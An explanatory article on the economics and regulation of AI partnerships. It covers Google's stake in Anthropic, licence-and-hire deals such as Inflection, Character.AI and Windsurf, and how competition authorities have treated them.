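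The greater danger is that those customers don't appear. Anthropic owes Amazon and Google these sums whether or not it uses the servers, and its filing showed $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) warns that a downturn in AI would also hurt people who own no AI shares.

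### Google earns money when Anthropic does

Google's Gemini models compete with Claude for many business customers. But Google may still earn money when a business chooses Claude, because it owns shares in Anthropic, rents it servers and charges a fee when customers buy Claude through Google's cloud. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, up from 11 percent in 2023.

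Here is what Google might earn from one customer, with invented figures:

| The customer buys | Google's profit |
|---|---|
| Gemini | $40 |
| Claude, through Google's cloud and on its servers | $5 in fees, $10 from servers and about $3 from its shares |
| Claude, through Amazon's cloud and on its servers | about $3 from its shares |

Google would still rather sell Gemini, but it loses $22 instead of $40 if the customer buys Claude through Google's cloud. That gives it a little less reason to cut Gemini's prices to win the sale. In this example the servers and fees matter more than the shares, so Google has a strong reason to get Claude's customers to buy through its cloud rather than Amazon's.

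Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so it can't order Anthropic to raise its prices, but it may learn a lot about the company. Anthropic's prospectus warns that cloud providers can see its prices and contract terms, and might give scarce computing capacity to themselves or to competitors they have invested in. It calls the conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Companies try to list every possible risk in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show that Google or Amazon has misused its position. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships when she chaired the FTC, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

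If Gemini loses customers to Claude, Google also recovers part of the loss through its stake. The $23 billion that Google invested before the share sale was worth about $137 billion at the offer price. When Google bought YouTube, by contrast, it gave up on its own product and needed YouTube to succeed.

### Hiring the staff and leaving the company

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large firm pays a start-up for permission to use its technology and hires its founders and other important staff. Much of the payment goes to the start-up's investors and other shareholders. The start-up keeps its name, customers and remaining staff.

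| | Inflection | Character.AI | Windsurf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Pi, a chatbot | Chatbots that play characters | Software that helps programmers |
| Other party | Microsoft, March 2024 | Google, August 2024 | Google, July 2025 |
| Reported price | $650 million | $2.7 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Who left | Two founders and most of about 70 staff | Both founders and about 30 staff | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff |
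| What became of it | Turned to selling AI to businesses | Kept its app but stopped building its own large models | Another start-up, Cognition, bought it within days |

Google bought YouTube mostly for its users. Character.AI had roughly 20 million monthly users, but Google hired some of its staff without acquiring those users. Chatbots have only weak network effects, and Google can already show a new product to more than a billion people, so another company's audience is worth less to Google now than in 2006. People who know how to build better models are much harder to find than users.

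Google particularly wanted Noam Shazeer, one of Character.AI's founders, who had helped invent the transformer and build Google's chatbot Meena. He left Google in 2021, frustrated that it wouldn't release the chatbot, and started Character.AI with his colleague Daniel De Freitas. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought both men back, and it gave Shazeer a leading role on Gemini.

Families later sued Character.AI, saying its chatbots had harmed their children, and in November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations. The families also sued Google, and in January 2026 both companies agreed to settle several of the cases. Not buying Character.AI didn't prevent Google from being sued, though a large firm may hope to avoid a start-up's legal troubles this way.

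OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. The deal fell through, reportedly because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would have extended to Windsurf's, and Microsoft sold a competing product. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI therefore seems to have helped block the sale. Google announced a deal to hire Windsurf's leaders on a Friday, and Cognition agreed to buy the rest of the company over the weekend. Cognition got the product, the brand and about $82 million a year in revenue. It soon laid off 30 people and offered buyouts to the other 200 or so. Google released its own programming tool, Antigravity, that November, with former Windsurf staff on the team.

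### How authorities have treated these deals

Merger law mostly covers deals that give one company control of, or strong influence over, another. Investing in a start-up or hiring its staff often gives the large firm neither. In the United States, companies must notify the authorities of large purchases of voting shares, but generally not of non-voting shares. Hiring staff or buying a non-exclusive licence usually doesn't require notification either, though buying an exclusive licence can.

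European and British authorities looked at several of the deals anyway:

| Deal | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Commission, 2024 | Not a merger, because Microsoft had not gained lasting control |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | UK, March 2025 | Not open to merger review, because Microsoft's influence had not become control |
| Amazon and Anthropic | UK, September 2024 | Not open to merger review, because Anthropic's British business was too small |
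| Google and Anthropic | UK, November 2024 | Not open to merger review, because Google lacked enough influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | UK, September 2024 | A merger, but unlikely to harm competition |
| Microsoft and Inflection | European Commission, September 2024 | A merger in substance, but the Commission dropped the case |

The Inflection decisions matter most for later deals. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority held that hiring a team and acquiring its know-how can amount to a merger, even if the company the team leaves stays in business. It allowed the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. The European Commission took a similar view of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff, but Inflection was too small in Europe for an ordinary review. Seven countries had asked the Commission to take the case, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled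 in an unrelated case that countries couldn't refer mergers they had no power to review themselves.

American authorities have investigated these partnerships but made few decisions about them. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It took no position on whether anyone had broken the law. The staff were concerned that the partnerships could make computing and engineers harder for other companies to get, could make it costly for an AI company to change cloud providers, and gave the cloud providers sensitive information that nobody else had.

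Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman a few days later, partly concurred with the report and partly dissented in a statement cited by Troutman (2025). In January 2026 he said the FTC would look at whether companies were using licence-and-hire deals to avoid merger review.

The government also tried to deal with Google's stake in Anthropic through the search case. In November 2024 the Justice Department proposed making Google sell its investments in AI companies, as part of an effort to help Google's competitors. Anthropic, one of those competitors, objected that this would hurt it, and in March 2025 the department dropped the idea because it might have unintended consequences.

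### Do the deals weaken rivals or pay for them?

The case for cloud-linked stakes is strong so far. Anthropic and OpenAI needed far more money and computing than ordinary start-up investors could easily provide in 2023, and both became serious competitors to the companies that helped fund them. According to FTC staff, developers saw partnerships as an important way to "keep ahead of the pack". Anthropic also has some bargaining power because it uses several cloud providers and can move work between them once it has met its minimum payments.

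In an older example, Microsoft bought $150 million of non-voting shares in Apple in 1997, when Apple was close to bankruptcy. The investment did little to remove Apple as a competitive threat. Apple is now worth $5.1 trillion and Microsoft $3.8 trillion, according to ABC News.

Anthropic and OpenAI are the most successful AI start-ups, though, so they are a poor guide to what happens to ordinary ones. A smaller company that depends on one cloud provider has much less power to resist a price rise or a shortage of servers. The argument that Anthropic needs Google's money is also weaker than it was in 2023, because Anthropic raised about $81 billion from its stock market debut. However, its commitment to buy computing from Google lasts until 2033.

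The evidence on licence-and-hire deals is less favourable. Microsoft hired Inflection's founders nine months after the start-up had raised $1.3 billion, and Inflection then stopped trying to compete with ChatGPT for ordinary users. Character.AI gave up building large models. Both companies survived, and the licences left them free to use their own technology, so neither case is quite a killer acquisition. But a start-up that loses the people who built its models may have little chance of building new ones.

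Both companies might have given up without these deals, because training models was becoming much more expensive and neither had found a way to pay for it. If so, the deals moved scarce engineers to companies that could afford to use them and returned some money to investors, who could put it into other start-ups.

The deals may do more lasting harm to the people who don't get hired. Staff at start-ups often accept lower pay in return for shares, expecting a sale to reward everyone. If the founders can leave with a few dozen colleagues, joining a start-up as its two-hundredth employee becomes less attractive. Some of Windsurf's newer staff reportedly stood to receive nothing from the Google deal, but Cognition then bought the company and gave them a share of the proceeds.
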